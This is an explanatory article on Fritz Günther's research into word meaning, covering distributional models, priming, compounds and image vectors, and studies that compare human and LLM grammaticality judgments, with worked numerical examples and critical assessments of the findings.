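# Fritz Günther: Research on Word Meaning and Tests of Large Language Models

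## Training, posts and early experiments

Fritz Günther is a psycholinguist at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin who studies how people represent word meanings. In most of this work, Günther builds a computational model from a large collection of text or images, uses it to calculate a number for each word or pair of words, and tests whether that number predicts what people do in an experiment. Günther has applied this method to compounds (words made of two words, such as "snowman") and to invented words, often with the psychologist Marco Marelli. Later work, mostly with the linguists Evelina Leivada and Vittoria Dentella, compares human speakers with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word part.

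### Career

Fritz Günther studied for a psychology degree with a minor in mathematics at the University of Tübingen from October 2008 to August 2013, according to the CV on the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin staff page *Dr. Fritz Günther*. Günther then did doctoral research until August 2017 in SFB 833, a Tübingen research centre on the construction of meaning, with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG). The psychologist Barbara Kaup supervised the doctorate, according to Günther's *CV*. From April to October 2015, Günther was a visiting researcher at CIMeC, the University of Trento's centre for mind and brain sciences, with a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service for most of that time.

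After six more months at the Tübingen centre, Günther held a postdoctoral position at the University of Milano-Bicocca from March 2018 to February 2020, then another in Tübingen until November 2021. Günther's doctoral thesis won a dissertation prize from the University of Tübingen in 2018 and third place in the 2019 dissertation contest of the German Psychological Society's general psychology section.

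In December 2021 Günther moved to Humboldt to lead a junior research group under the DFG's Emmy Noether Programme, which lets early-career researchers run their own groups. The group's title is "What's in a name?". Theories of language traditionally treat the link between a word and its concept as arbitrary, and the group asks how free the choice of a name is. Once German has "Telefon", "Mobiltelefon" is an obvious name for a portable phone, though German speakers mostly settled on "Handy". Names also carry attitudes. The migrations that German calls the "Völkerwanderung", the wandering of peoples, are called the barbarian invasions in Italian. The DFG's project description, *What's in a name?*, lists planned studies of when speakers coin a new word and which one they choose, how social status affects whose word wins when two people start with different ones, and how a name affects people's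 associations and feelings about the thing it names.

Since October 2025 Günther has been a stand-in guest professor of psychological methods at Humboldt, while the group leader post is on hold. The university still listed the guest professorship in late August 2026.

The DFG's record of Günther's grants, *Professor Dr. Fritz Günther*, also lists a completed fellowship on noun compounds and a current project on semantic similarity in bilinguals and language models, with Leivada as co-investigator. Another project, with the Humboldt psychologist Rasha Abdel Rahman, runs from October 2024 to September 2027. It builds a working computer model from a verbal theory of how people find the right word for a picture while another word distracts them. From 2026 Günther also has funding in a DFG priority programme on the assessment and safe use of language models.

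### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Nearly all of this research uses distributional models, which learn what words mean from the contexts in which they occur in large text collections. The underlying assumption, the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar contexts. A distributional model represents each word by a list of numbers, its word vector. In the simplest case the numbers are just counts. Suppose that a small collection of texts gives these counts for three words in three contexts:

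| | feed | street | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| cat | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Each vector in the table has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The cosine for dog and cat is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96, and for dog and car it is (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.48. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Dog and cat can have a high cosine without ever appearing together, as long as they appear near the same words.

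Real models have thousands of contexts and process the counts further. Günther's early papers use two such models. In Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a context is a whole document, so the table has a row for each word and a column for each document. In the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), the contexts of a word are the other words within a few places of it. LSA is therefore better at identifying words that belong to the same topic, such as "dog" and "kennel", while HAL is better at identifying words that could replace one another, such as "dog" and "cat".

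Günther, Dudschig and Kaup describe the LSA procedure in *LSAfun*. After counting, a weighting step reduces the influence of very frequent words, which carry little information about meaning. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the weighted table M as a product of three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ. The rows of U are word vectors, the rows of V are document vectors, and Σ holds a weight for each dimension. Keeping only the 300 or so strongest dimensions removes noise. The decomposition also uses indirect evidence, because two words that each occur with a third move closer together. The paper cites an estimate that about 70% of a word's nearest neighbours in LSA never share a document with it.

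LSAfun is a free package for the statistics language R, published online in November 2014. Users load a ready-made vector space, since the package does not build them. It then computes cosines, lists a word's nearest neighbours, draws maps of them, or picks random words whose similarity to a given word falls within a chosen range. This last function is central to the priming experiments.

### Do cosines predict response times?

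By then, LSA had correctly answered 51.5% of the synonym questions on an English test for foreign learners, close to the learners' average of 52.5%. But such a score does not show that similarity in the model matches similarity in people's minds, and a model that contains only text statistics might well miss what makes words similar to people. Günther's 2017 thesis, *The cognitive relevance of distributional semantic models*, is named after this problem and includes offprints of published papers.

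Priming can be used to test it. People see a word, the prime, and then a string of letters, the target, and press a key to indicate whether the target is a real word. They usually respond faster if the prime is close to the target in meaning. Earlier researchers had mostly taken experiments that already showed priming and checked whether the related pairs had higher cosines than the unrelated ones. This method can show that priming comes with a difference in cosine, but not that such a difference is enough to produce priming, because it leaves out pairs that differ in cosine but show no priming.

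Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Latent semantic analysis cosines as a cognitive similarity measure*, chose word pairs by their cosines instead. They fixed a set of words and assigned each a range of cosine values. For each word, they listed all the words within that range, shuffled the list, and took the first one that met their criteria for length and frequency, so no experimenter could favour pairs that looked promising. They used the resulting 200 pairs in two experiments, swapping prime and target in one of them. Higher cosines were associated with faster responses in both.

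The vectors in these experiments came from only about 5 million words of text, too few for stable estimates, and high cosines were so rare that the word pairs covered little more than the lower half of the scale. The same team therefore repeated the work in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities* (Günther, Dudschig and Kaup, 2016), using a corpus of about 880 million words. The targets were 200 German nouns, 20 for each of ten bands of cosine from 0 to 1, each with a randomly drawn prime. The prime stayed on screen for half a second, followed by a blank screen for another half second and then the target. One experiment, with 44 people, used LSA to choose the pairs, and the other, with 43 different people, used HAL.

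The replication succeeded, though not in every cell:

| Pairs chosen with | Effect of LSA cosine | Effect of HAL cosine |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | −0.025 (p = 0.132) | −0.056 (p = 0.004) |
| HAL | −0.050 (p = 0.002) | −0.046 (p = 0.005) |
| Both, pooled | −0.028 (p = 0.001) | −0.039 (p < 0.001) |

The numbers are changes in the logarithm of response time as the cosine goes from 0 to 1. In the pooled data, the HAL effect is a speedup of about 4%, or about 23 milliseconds on a 600-millisecond response. This effect is small, and it is an average over many people and word pairs, so it doesn't help much in predicting how quickly one person will respond to one pair.

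LSA cosines did not predict priming in one experiment, even though its word pairs had been chosen using LSA. Günther and colleagues take this as a sign that HAL is the better predictor, and suggest that priming depends more on whether one word can replace the other than on whether the two regularly occur together. The evidence for ranking HAL above LSA is thin, since the two sets of cosines correlated at 0.91 and the models' fit to the pooled data differed only slightly. In *Cognitive plausibility of count-based versus prediction-based word embeddings*, Dudschig, Günther and Mackenzie (2026) reanalysed published data on the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word does not fit its context. HAL again did better than LSA, and word2vec, a newer model that learns vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, had an advantage over the counting models.

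The priming results leave open whether the effect is automatic. The target appeared a full second after the prime first appeared, which gave people time to guess what was coming. Real words also outnumbered nonwords two to one, which can encourage strategies too. The replication paper acknowledges both points, but argues that people who guess must draw on some knowledge of which words go together, and that the cosines would still track that knowledge. This seems right, but it supports a more modest claim, that the cosines reflect something people know about words, and leaves open how people use that knowledge.

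### Learning words from text alone

A cosine relates words only to other words. Many psychologists doubt that meaning can work this way. Their standard example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown symbols. They think words need grounding, a link between a word's meaning and perception or action. Yet people understand many words for things they have never encountered. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper that Günther co-wrote, describes one way this could happen. Someone who has never seen a zebra can read that it is a horse with black and white stripes, and use the grounding of "horse" and "stripes" to understand "zebra".

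Günther's experiments on this idea use a known effect of vertical position. People who see "cloud" are quicker to move a hand up than down, and the reverse is true for "basement". This happens even when the task is only to respond to the colour of the letters, so the word's meaning is irrelevant. Other researchers had found the same congruency effect with invented words for new objects that participants had seen high or low in front of them. In the five experiments of *Symbol grounding without direct experience* (Günther, Dudschig and Kaup, 2018), participants instead learned invented words purely from language. The invented words were paired with real words for high or low things, replaced such words in sentences, or were introduced as new names for these things or as names for new concepts put together from them. The planned sample was 45 people per experiment.

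None of the five experiments showed a congruency effect, although participants could say correctly whether each new word belonged up or down. They had understood that part of the meaning, but it apparently did not affect their hand movements. A pilot experiment with eight familiar words had produced the effect, so the method could detect it.

A different task produced a different result. In *Immediate sensorimotor grounding of novel concepts learned from language alone*, Günther, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) taught people that a "mende" was, for example, a bionic foot or an enhanced head. The participants then read sentences such as "You scratch your mende" and judged whether they made sense, answering by moving a hand up or down. They answered faster when the movement matched the position of the body part. Since the word "mende" has no association with up or down by itself, the effect must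 have come from what people had learned about it.

Zhang and An (2022), in *Sensorimotor Grounding of Chinese Novel Concepts Constructed From Language Alone*, adapted the design for Chinese, with concepts such as Bluetooth socks and a heated ceiling. When the sentences spelled out the concepts, 46 participants responded 88 milliseconds faster if direction and position matched. The difference was 135 milliseconds among 43 participants who saw only the invented names. The task cannot support Zhang and An's claim that the activation is automatic, because judging whether a sentence makes sense requires thinking about its meaning.

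Two explanations remained for the null results of 2018: words learned from text may never produce the automatic effect, or the participants may not have learned the words well enough. Günther, Press and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation with the letter-colour task in *The limits of automatic sensorimotor processing during word processing*, which appeared in print in 2022. In two experiments, participants read texts of roughly 400 to 500 words about a bleak future world with features such as an artificial sun or an underground city, slept, and read the texts again in the morning before the test. One of these experiments added an extra day of study and a quiz that participants had to repeat until every answer was right. Two more experiments used familiar words instead of invented ones, for things that people rarely or never experience directly.

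| Words | Participants | p for a congruency effect | Published odds in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with a night's sleep | 46 | 0.183 | 44 to 1 |
| Invented, with extra study and a quiz | 45 | 0.067 | 20 to 1 |
| Familiar, such as "Hades" and "supernova" | 45 | 0.180 | 43 to 1 |
| Familiar, after a check that people knew them, such as "sperm whale" and "Jupiter" | 44 | 0.711 | 97 to 1 |

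This is why the title refers to "limits". Günther and colleagues conclude that language can connect a new word to perception and action, as the 2020 experiments indicate, but that the connection is too weak to become active unless a task makes people think about the word's meaning. On this account, people need direct experience of the thing itself for the effect to be automatic.

The published odds make the null result look firmer than it is. They rest on an approximation that penalises an additional effect more heavily as the sample grows, and the figures match a sample size that counts every trial, around 11,000 per experiment. Counting participants instead reduces the 20 to 1 in the second row to about 1.3 to 1, and the 97 to 1 in the last row to about 6 to 1. The estimates in all four experiments also lean slightly towards a congruency effect. The team chose its sample size to detect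 an effect as large as the one for words with direct experience, so the experiments could have missed a much weaker one. The safer conclusion is that the effect is weaker, rather than absent, without direct experience.

The positive result is also open to question, because its sentence task closely resembles classic experiments whose effect a large collaboration between laboratories failed to replicate. In those experiments, people responded faster when a hand movement matched the action in a sentence. The 2021 paper mentions the failure but argues that its own effect concerns single words and has held up across many studies. This argument supports the letter-colour task much more than the 2020 sentence result, for which the main independent support so far is the Chinese study.

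## Models of word meaning, with Marco Marelli and others

The priming experiments tested whether word vectors predict behaviour. Many psychologists doubted that models built from such vectors could be theories of the mind, however well they predicted behaviour. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) responded to these doubts in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*. They read the descriptions of distributional models in the 1,000 most-cited articles that refer to the original LSA paper, and collected the recurring objections.

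### Are word vectors a theory of the mind?

Günther and colleagues argue that distributional models are relevant to psychology, against the common objection that they are only engineering tools for uses such as search engines and essay grading. They say the models rest on a claim about people, that they learn what a word means from the contexts in which they meet it. Unlike many theories in psychology, this one comes with a program that turns it into numerical predictions. The best models' cosines correlate at around 0.8 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, about as well as the raters agree with one another.

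Critics also call the models implausible as accounts of learning. LSA needs the whole table of counts at once and has to process it again when new text arrives, and hardly anyone thinks people do that. Defenders reply that newer models avoid the problem. Word2vec, for example, goes through a text word by word and adjusts its numbers a little after each wrong prediction. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning, works in much the same way.

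These replies are sound, but the standard they meet is low. Günther and colleagues hold that a theory counts as psychological because of what it is about, so even a false theory of word meaning would qualify. They accept that a theory's quality is a separate question, and that good predictions support a model of what people compute without necessarily showing how they compute it. They also need different models to answer different objections. Word2vec learns step by step, topic models have dimensions that people can label (such as "drama" or "science"), and other models use images. No single model did all of this, and Günther and colleagues name a unified model as a goal for future research.

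The objection that word vectors lack grounding is harder to answer. Günther and colleagues argue that researchers train the models on text alone because text is convenient, being plentiful and already divided into words. The distributional hypothesis doesn't require contexts to be linguistic. The inventors of LSA had suggested adding pictures to the table as extra columns, so that "rabbit" and "hare" would have entries for the pictures with rabbits in them. Researchers have since combined text with images, sounds and smells, and the combined models predict human similarity ratings better than text-only ones.

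Text also carries a lot of information about the physical world, since people write about what they perceive. Other researchers had used the vectors of city names to recover roughly where the cities lie on a map, and this also worked for places in Middle-earth.

The map result shows that facts about the world can be found in text, but this is less than grounding. Günther's course slides, *Large-scale language and vision models of concept representation* (2023), compare a text-only model's knowledge of how things look to that of a person blind from birth. If any experience can be a context, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that people learn from what occurs together. Some grounding theorists already believe that, and Günther and colleagues say that one well-known grounding theory could be called a distributional model. This broader theory removes much of the conflict, but most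 experiments don't test it because they use vectors from text alone. The 2019 paper also acknowledges that the models only observe, while many grounding theorists think that meaning comes from acting on things and dealing with other people.

### CAOSS, a model of compounds

Another objection was that a distributional model like LSA has vectors only for words in its text collection, while people understand word combinations they have never met. Arthur Glenberg, a prominent critic who later worked with Günther on the "mende" experiments, had argued in 2000 that a model of meaning must be able to do the same.

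Compounds are a good test case. Marelli (2017), in *Evaluating the impact of relations in compound processing*, gives the example of "snow building", which people take to mean a building made of snow even if they have never heard it before. Marelli, Gagné and Spalding (2017), in *Compounding as Abstract Operation in Semantic Space*, introduced a model of this process, called CAOSS after the initials of the title. It calculates a compound's vector c from the vectors of its modifier, u, and its head, v:

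c = M·u + H·v

M and H are matrices, square tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. M represents how a word's meaning generally changes when the word is a modifier, and H does the same for heads. The model learns both from existing compounds, such as "snowman", that are common enough in text to have vectors of their own. Training finds the M and H whose results come closest, on average, to these vectors. The same matrices then work for any pair of nouns, including pairs that nobody has ever put together.

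A made-up example with two dimensions shows why word order matters. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for boats and water and the second for buildings, with boat = (2, 0) and house = (0, 2). Adding the two vectors gives (2, 2) in either order, so "boathouse" and "houseboat" would mean the same thing. Now suppose that training has produced these matrices:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
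| M | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| H | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Applying a matrix to a vector means multiplying each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For "boathouse", M·boat = (1×2 + 0×0, 1×2 + 1×0) = (2, 2) and H·house = (0, 4), which add up to (2, 6). For "houseboat", M·house = (0, 2) and H·boat = (4, 0), which add up to (4, 2).

| Compound | Vector | Cosine with "boat" | Cosine with "house" |
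|---|---|---|---|
| boathouse | (2, 6) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| houseboat | (4, 2) | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Each compound ends up closer to its head, as it should, since a houseboat is a kind of boat. If M and H were identical, the order of the words would make no difference.

In this example, "boat" as a modifier also gains a link to buildings that it lacks on its own. Real words can change much more. "Bill" by itself usually has to do with laws or payments, but in "hornbill" and "razorbill" it refers to a bird. In *CAOSS and Transcendence*, Günther and Marelli (2023) used the model to measure such changes by comparing a word's ordinary vector with its vector after M or H is applied. They checked the measure against a large database of human ratings of how much of its meaning a word keeps in a compound.

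Marelli and colleagues tested CAOSS on response times to new compounds. Earlier experiments had shown that these times depend on the relation between the two words, such as "made of" or "about", and that modifiers and heads contribute differently to this effect. The model's predictions matched both patterns. The researchers concluded that people could learn such relations from ordinary language use.

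### Testing the compound models

In *Understanding Karma Police*, Günther and Marelli (2016) had already used a related method to study why "school bus" sounds plausible and "saddle olive" does not. This method uses a separate matrix for each modifier to transform the vector of the head, whereas CAOSS has a single matrix, M, for all modifiers. The plausibility ratings came from an existing study in which people rated, from 0 to 4, how much sense 2,160 noun pairs made as single concepts. Half of the pairs, such as "bike pants", occur in a collection of 7 billion words. The other half are the same pairs reversed, such as "pants bike", which the raters had probably never come across. Günther and Marelli dropped modifiers with too few examples to train a matrix, which left 1,699 pairs.

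Compounds got higher ratings when their vectors were closer to the head's. "Orange juice" has a high cosine with its head and "milk mouse" a low one. Closeness to the modifier helped only up to a point:

| Cosine between compound and modifier | Examples | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "book mirror", "house rainbow" | Lower, since it is unclear what the modifier adds |
| Medium | "beach house", "bike seat" | Higher |
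| High | "engine car", "shirt dress" | Lower, since the modifier is redundant |

The drop for redundant modifiers disappeared when the compound was also very close to its head. But many of those compounds were established ones like "swimming pool", so familiarity may explain the exception. When the modifier's contribution was unclear, it helped a little if the two nouns were similar, as in "pie salmon", where both are foods.

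The full statistical model explained 67% of the variation in the ratings. This figure overstates how much the vectors explain, because the model also included word length, the frequency of the pair, and a separate adjustment for each modifier and each head. Günther and Marelli also chose the model's terms step by step using the same ratings, so it would probably do worse on new compounds. They leave open whether people use the information that the cosines capture.

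People who give ratings have time to think about what a compound could mean. Response times can show whether people combine the meanings of its parts even when they have no reason to. Earlier research compared transparent compounds like "teabag" with opaque ones like "ladybird" and found inconsistent results. In *Enter sand-man*, Günther and Marelli (2019) attributed these inconsistencies to the way transparency was measured. Researchers had compared the compound's meaning with that of each part, but had ignored the meaning that results from combining the parts. Measures based on this combined meaning predicted how quickly people recognised compounds in a large data set, and revealed effects the older measures missed.

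The best evidence that people combine meanings automatically comes from invented compounds. In *Trying to make it work*, Günther and Marelli (2020) showed people hundreds of them, including "bridgemill", which is fairly easy to interpret, and "radiosauce", which is not. One group judged whether each compound made sense, and another judged whether it was an existing word. In both tasks, people were slower to reject a compound if its parts combined well according to the model's measure. Combining the parts' meanings doesn't help people decide whether "bridgemill" is an existing word and only slows them down, so they probably do it unintentionally.

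A compound can also have several readings. A "wood brush" might be a brush for wood or one made of wood. In *Patterns in CAOSS*, Günther and Marelli (2022) trained a simple linear regression to predict from a compound's vector how people's interpretations vary. The regression did better than random baselines for both familiar and new compounds, which shows that a single vector can contain information about several readings, though random baselines are easy to beat. In *Gold student meets star model*, Günther, Bell and Schäfer (2025) let people explain new compounds in their own words. In existing data, the length of a compound's vector was the best predictor of how varied the explanations were. They then chose new compounds whose vectors differed widely in length and found the same pattern.

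What CAOSS learns is partly language-specific. In *The language-invariant aspect of compounding*, Günther and Marelli (2018) found that a model trained on English compounds partially predicted the meanings of German compounds but failed on Italian ones.

### ViSpa, vectors from images

*ViSpa (Vision Spaces)* (Günther, Marelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that represents what things look like as vectors, much as distributional models represent words. The vectors come from a neural network that had learned to sort photographs into categories. The version in Günther's course slides, VGG-F, has 1,000 categories. It takes in a photograph as the red, green and blue values of 224 × 224 points and passes them through eight layers. Units in the first five layers respond to small areas, and units in the last three combine information from the whole image. The sixth and seventh layers have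 4,096 units each, and the activity of these units is the image's vector. Averaging the vectors of many photographs with the same label gives a prototype, which represents what an alpaca, for example, generally looks like.

The team compared ViSpa's cosines with human behaviour in five large studies:

| Task | Material | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how alike the things named by two words look | 3,000 word pairs | 480 |
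| Judge how alike two images look | 3,000 image pairs | 480 |
| Judge how typical an image is of a word | 1,500 words with 5 images each | 900 |
| Tell apart two images shown in quick succession | 3,000 image pairs | 750 |
| Tell real images from scrambled ones, each after another image | 3,000 image pairs | 750 |

The cosines predicted people's responses in all five, including speed and errors in the last two. This is broad support, but Günther's slides show effects from different layers for different tasks: the sixth for judgments about images, the fifth for judgments about words, and the first for errors with scrambled images. Being able to choose a different layer for each task makes it easier to find one that fits people's responses.

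In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2024) found that vectors from newer image-classification networks predicted people's judgments of visual similarity no better than those from 2014 and 2015 networks, even though the newer networks were far more accurate at classifying images. The team suspects that newer networks are too specialised in telling very similar categories apart.

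Günther, Petilli and colleagues also used ViSpa to study grounding. In *Images of the unseen* (2022), they trained a linear regression on 7,801 words to predict a word's image vector from its text vector. They then applied it to 371 other words, including abstract ones like "jealousy", and asked people to choose between the image the model predicted and a random one. People tended to choose the predicted image even for the most abstract words, though the preference was stronger for concrete ones. So text contains enough information to make a reasonable guess at a fitting image. The task required people to pick an image, so it doesn't show whether they form such an image when they simply read the word.

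### What a correlation can establish

Nearly all of these results are correlations between a number from a model and something people do. Their main strength is that the numbers come from text or images, not from the behaviour they predict. In his slides, Günther contrasts this with a popular method that collects similarity ratings and estimates the mental representations most likely to have produced them. Such an estimate may describe the ratings well, but it can't explain why people find a lion more similar to a tiger than to a bathtub. If a text model predicts the ratings, then language contains enough information to predict them, and people could have got that information from language.

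The fact that cosines predict priming doesn't show that people learned word meanings from language. If people learned all their concepts by seeing and handling things, and only then wrote about them, "dog" and "cat" would still appear in similar contexts, because dogs and cats are similar, and the cosines would still predict priming. Günther and colleagues distinguish two versions of the distributional hypothesis, both of which are consistent with correlations between cosines and behaviour. In the weak version, a word's contexts follow from its meaning. In the strong version, the contexts also determine the meaning.

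One of Günther's studies shows how strongly text reflects its writers. In *Language statistics as a window into mental representations*, Günther and Rinaldi (2022) looked at words for body parts in very different languages. The statistics resembled the sensory homunculus, a distorted human figure in which each part is as large as its share of the brain areas for sensation and movement. They did not match the parts' physical size. To find out what people learn from text, researchers therefore have to control which texts they read, as the experiments with invented words like "mende" did.

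A correlation may also be due to some other factor related to the model's numbers, which statistical controls can help rule out. In *Data-driven computational models reveal perceptual simulation in word processing*, Petilli, Günther and colleagues (2021) analysed priming data and found that people responded faster when the two words named things that look alike, even after accounting for the similarity of the words' text vectors. Knowledge of how things look therefore seems to matter in a task that uses only words. But this knowledge need not take the form of a mental image, and the text vectors may have missed some similarity in meaning between words for things that look alike.

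### BERT and invented words

Most distributional models give "mouse" the same vector in a sentence about cheese and in one about computers. Günther and colleagues defended this in 2019 by pointing out that the vector lies between two groups of neighbours, so both meanings can be recovered from it. The defence is unnecessary for newer neural language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence and computes a new vector each time a word occurs.

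Cassani, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Modulations and Stability in Large Language Models*, compared BERT's vectors with human data on single words, such as similarity ratings and priming, and on words in sentences. They found that a word's vectors share a stable core, which would explain why people can understand a word in isolation. The vectors also shift systematically with the sentence, even within a single dictionary sense. One model can therefore account for both kinds of data. BERT is less convincing as a model of how people arrive at a meaning, because it uses the words before and after a word at once, while a listener has to wait for the rest of the sentence.

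Language models can assign vectors to words that don't exist. FastText, for example, learns vectors for short strings of letters, such as "mou" and "ous" in "mouse", and combines them into a vector for any new string. In *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, De Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) used 18 language models to examine definitions that people had made up for invented words such as "knackets" and "spechy". In the models' vector spaces, the invented words were closer to their own definitions than to those of other words. The team confirmed this in a preregistered study with new words and definitions.

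The models did not write these definitions, and the result shows only that people's guesses are not arbitrary. Resemblance to real words could explain much of the result. In *Valence without meaning* (2024), Gatti, Raveling and colleagues asked people how pleasant or unpleasant invented words seemed. The best predictors of the ratings were the words' letters and the real words that look similar. Spelling may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Zero-shot pseudowords memorability via representational content analysis*, Gatti and Günther predicted how memorable 2,100 invented words would be, and fastText vectors improved the predictions beyond those based on spelling and frequency.

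### How people coin words

The same methods can also be used to study how people find a word for a meaning. Pugacheva and Günther (2024), in *Lexical choice and word formation in a taboo game paradigm*, gave people a word and asked for a single-word substitute that would let others guess it. Existing words were closer in meaning to the target than newly coined ones. But other participants were more likely to guess the target from a new compound than from an existing word, perhaps because a new compound can give two clues at once. Cosine similarity to the target is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a word communicates.

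Coining a word is risky because the listener may not understand it. Günther, Raveling and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people take this risk in *"This is a monkeylope!"*, a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants named pictures of real animals and of invented ones that differed from real animals to varying degrees. They could either answer freely or had to use a single word. The pictures appeared alone or beside two others, which were based on either different animals or the same one. Each picture appeared repeatedly.

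How often people coined words clearly depended on how far the animal was from known ones, the answer format, and whether other pictures were present. How often a picture had appeared made no difference, at least in this setting. The team had expected repetition to matter because people who repeatedly talk about the same thing build up shared knowledge, or common ground, that they can rely on when choosing a name. Participants also tended to give more detail than they needed to pick out the right animal, contrary to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be no more informative than necessary.

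## Comparing language models with people on grammar

Günther's research on word meaning tests whether numbers from a model predict people's behaviour. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (PNAS, 2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada instead asked both models and people to judge whether sentences are grammatical. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Dentella and Leivada designed the research, Dentella carried it out, and Günther analysed the data. The ethics committee of Günther's department at Humboldt approved the experiment with people. The three have since published together on model size, comprehension, and what can be learned about grammar from a model's probabilities.

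### Asking models for judgments

Linguists have long used grammaticality judgments to find out which sentences belong to people's language. Researchers can also ask an LLM whether a sentence is grammatical and score its written answer, a method known as prompting. The PNAS study used 80 English sentences covering eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some of the errors are easy to miss. For example, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" compares a number of couples with one person.

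The researchers asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which gave 800 answers per model. Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, answered the same question by pressing one of two keys.

| Model | Tested | Correct | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
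| text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | January 2023 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them, because half of the sentences were grammatical. All three models did only slightly better than chance, and they differed mainly in how often they answered yes. Text-davinci-003 did very well on grammatical sentences only because it accepted nearly every sentence.

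People and models did not differ reliably on grammatical sentences, but people did far better on ungrammatical ones. People's estimated advantage in the odds of a correct answer was about seven times as large for ungrammatical sentences as for grammatical ones. People also became more accurate as the sentences were repeated, while the models as a group did not. The design may have helped people here. Each participant repeatedly saw ten sentences testing a single phenomenon, which made the contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences easier to notice, whereas the models got all eight phenomena mixed together.

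Günther and his coauthors also measured the stability of the answers. They counted oscillations, which are changes from one answer to the next for the same sentence, and deviations, which are the less common answers among the ten given for that sentence.

| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

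The last two sequences, YYYYYNNNNN and YNYNYNYNYN, have equal deviations because each contains five yeses and five noes, but the first switches only once and the second switches every time. The models averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence, and on ungrammatical sentences they were less stable than people on both measures.

Stability is hard to interpret on its own. A model that always answers yes is perfectly stable, and text-davinci-003, which had the strongest bias toward yes, was the most stable of the three. The researchers also left the models on their default settings, under which such models choose words partly at random, and this probably caused some of the variation in their answers. The randomness doesn't explain the accuracy results. When the analysis used only the more common answer to each sentence, the share of yeses rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and the models still failed on ungrammatical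 sentences.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that models at this stage of development should not serve as theories of human language.

### Objections from Hu and colleagues

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) used the same sentences to argue the opposite in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They mainly object that the question tests more than grammar, because answering it also requires knowing what "grammatically correct" means, and people can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules.

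They therefore measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a sentence, so less likely sentences have higher surprisal. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, forming a minimal pair. A model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People got only 47.1% right on those sentences. The surprisal differences also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

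Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Some of the disagreement between participants and the key was systematic, though the PNAS study had attributed people's errors to things like tiredness and distraction. One group of participants accepted every sentence in which "themselves" refers to a single person, as many English speakers do. Participants also accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are marked ungrammatical in the key, in 43% of their answers. A model that accepts such a sentence is marked wrong, even though a large share of native speakers accept it too.

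Finally, people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could give any response. When Hu and colleagues gave models the exact instructions that people had seen, the yes-bias disappeared in all of them except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the PNAS study had not included, scored higher than people even by the original answer key, but the two davinci models stayed near chance. These results support the PNAS finding for the davinci models but show that it does not hold for LLMs in general.

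### Pairs and cut-offs

Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that the test held models to a different standard from people. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a lower surprisal than its partner. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, they argued, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences below it and ungrammatical ones above. The best possible cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the 59% and 56% from prompting. A further analysis of 13 open models gave between 55% and 61%.

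Near-perfect scores on pairs and poor scores with a cut-off can come from the same data. Here are invented surprisals for two minimal pairs:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with common words | 40 | 45 |
| Long sentence with rare words | 60 | 66 |

Both pairs are in the right order, so the score on minimal pairs is 100%. But no cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the long sentence has a high surprisal whether or not it contains an error. A cut-off of 42 wrongly rejects the grammatical sentence at 60, and a cut-off of 63 wrongly accepts the ungrammatical one at 45. Each gets three of the four sentences right, while a cut-off of 50 gets only two right.

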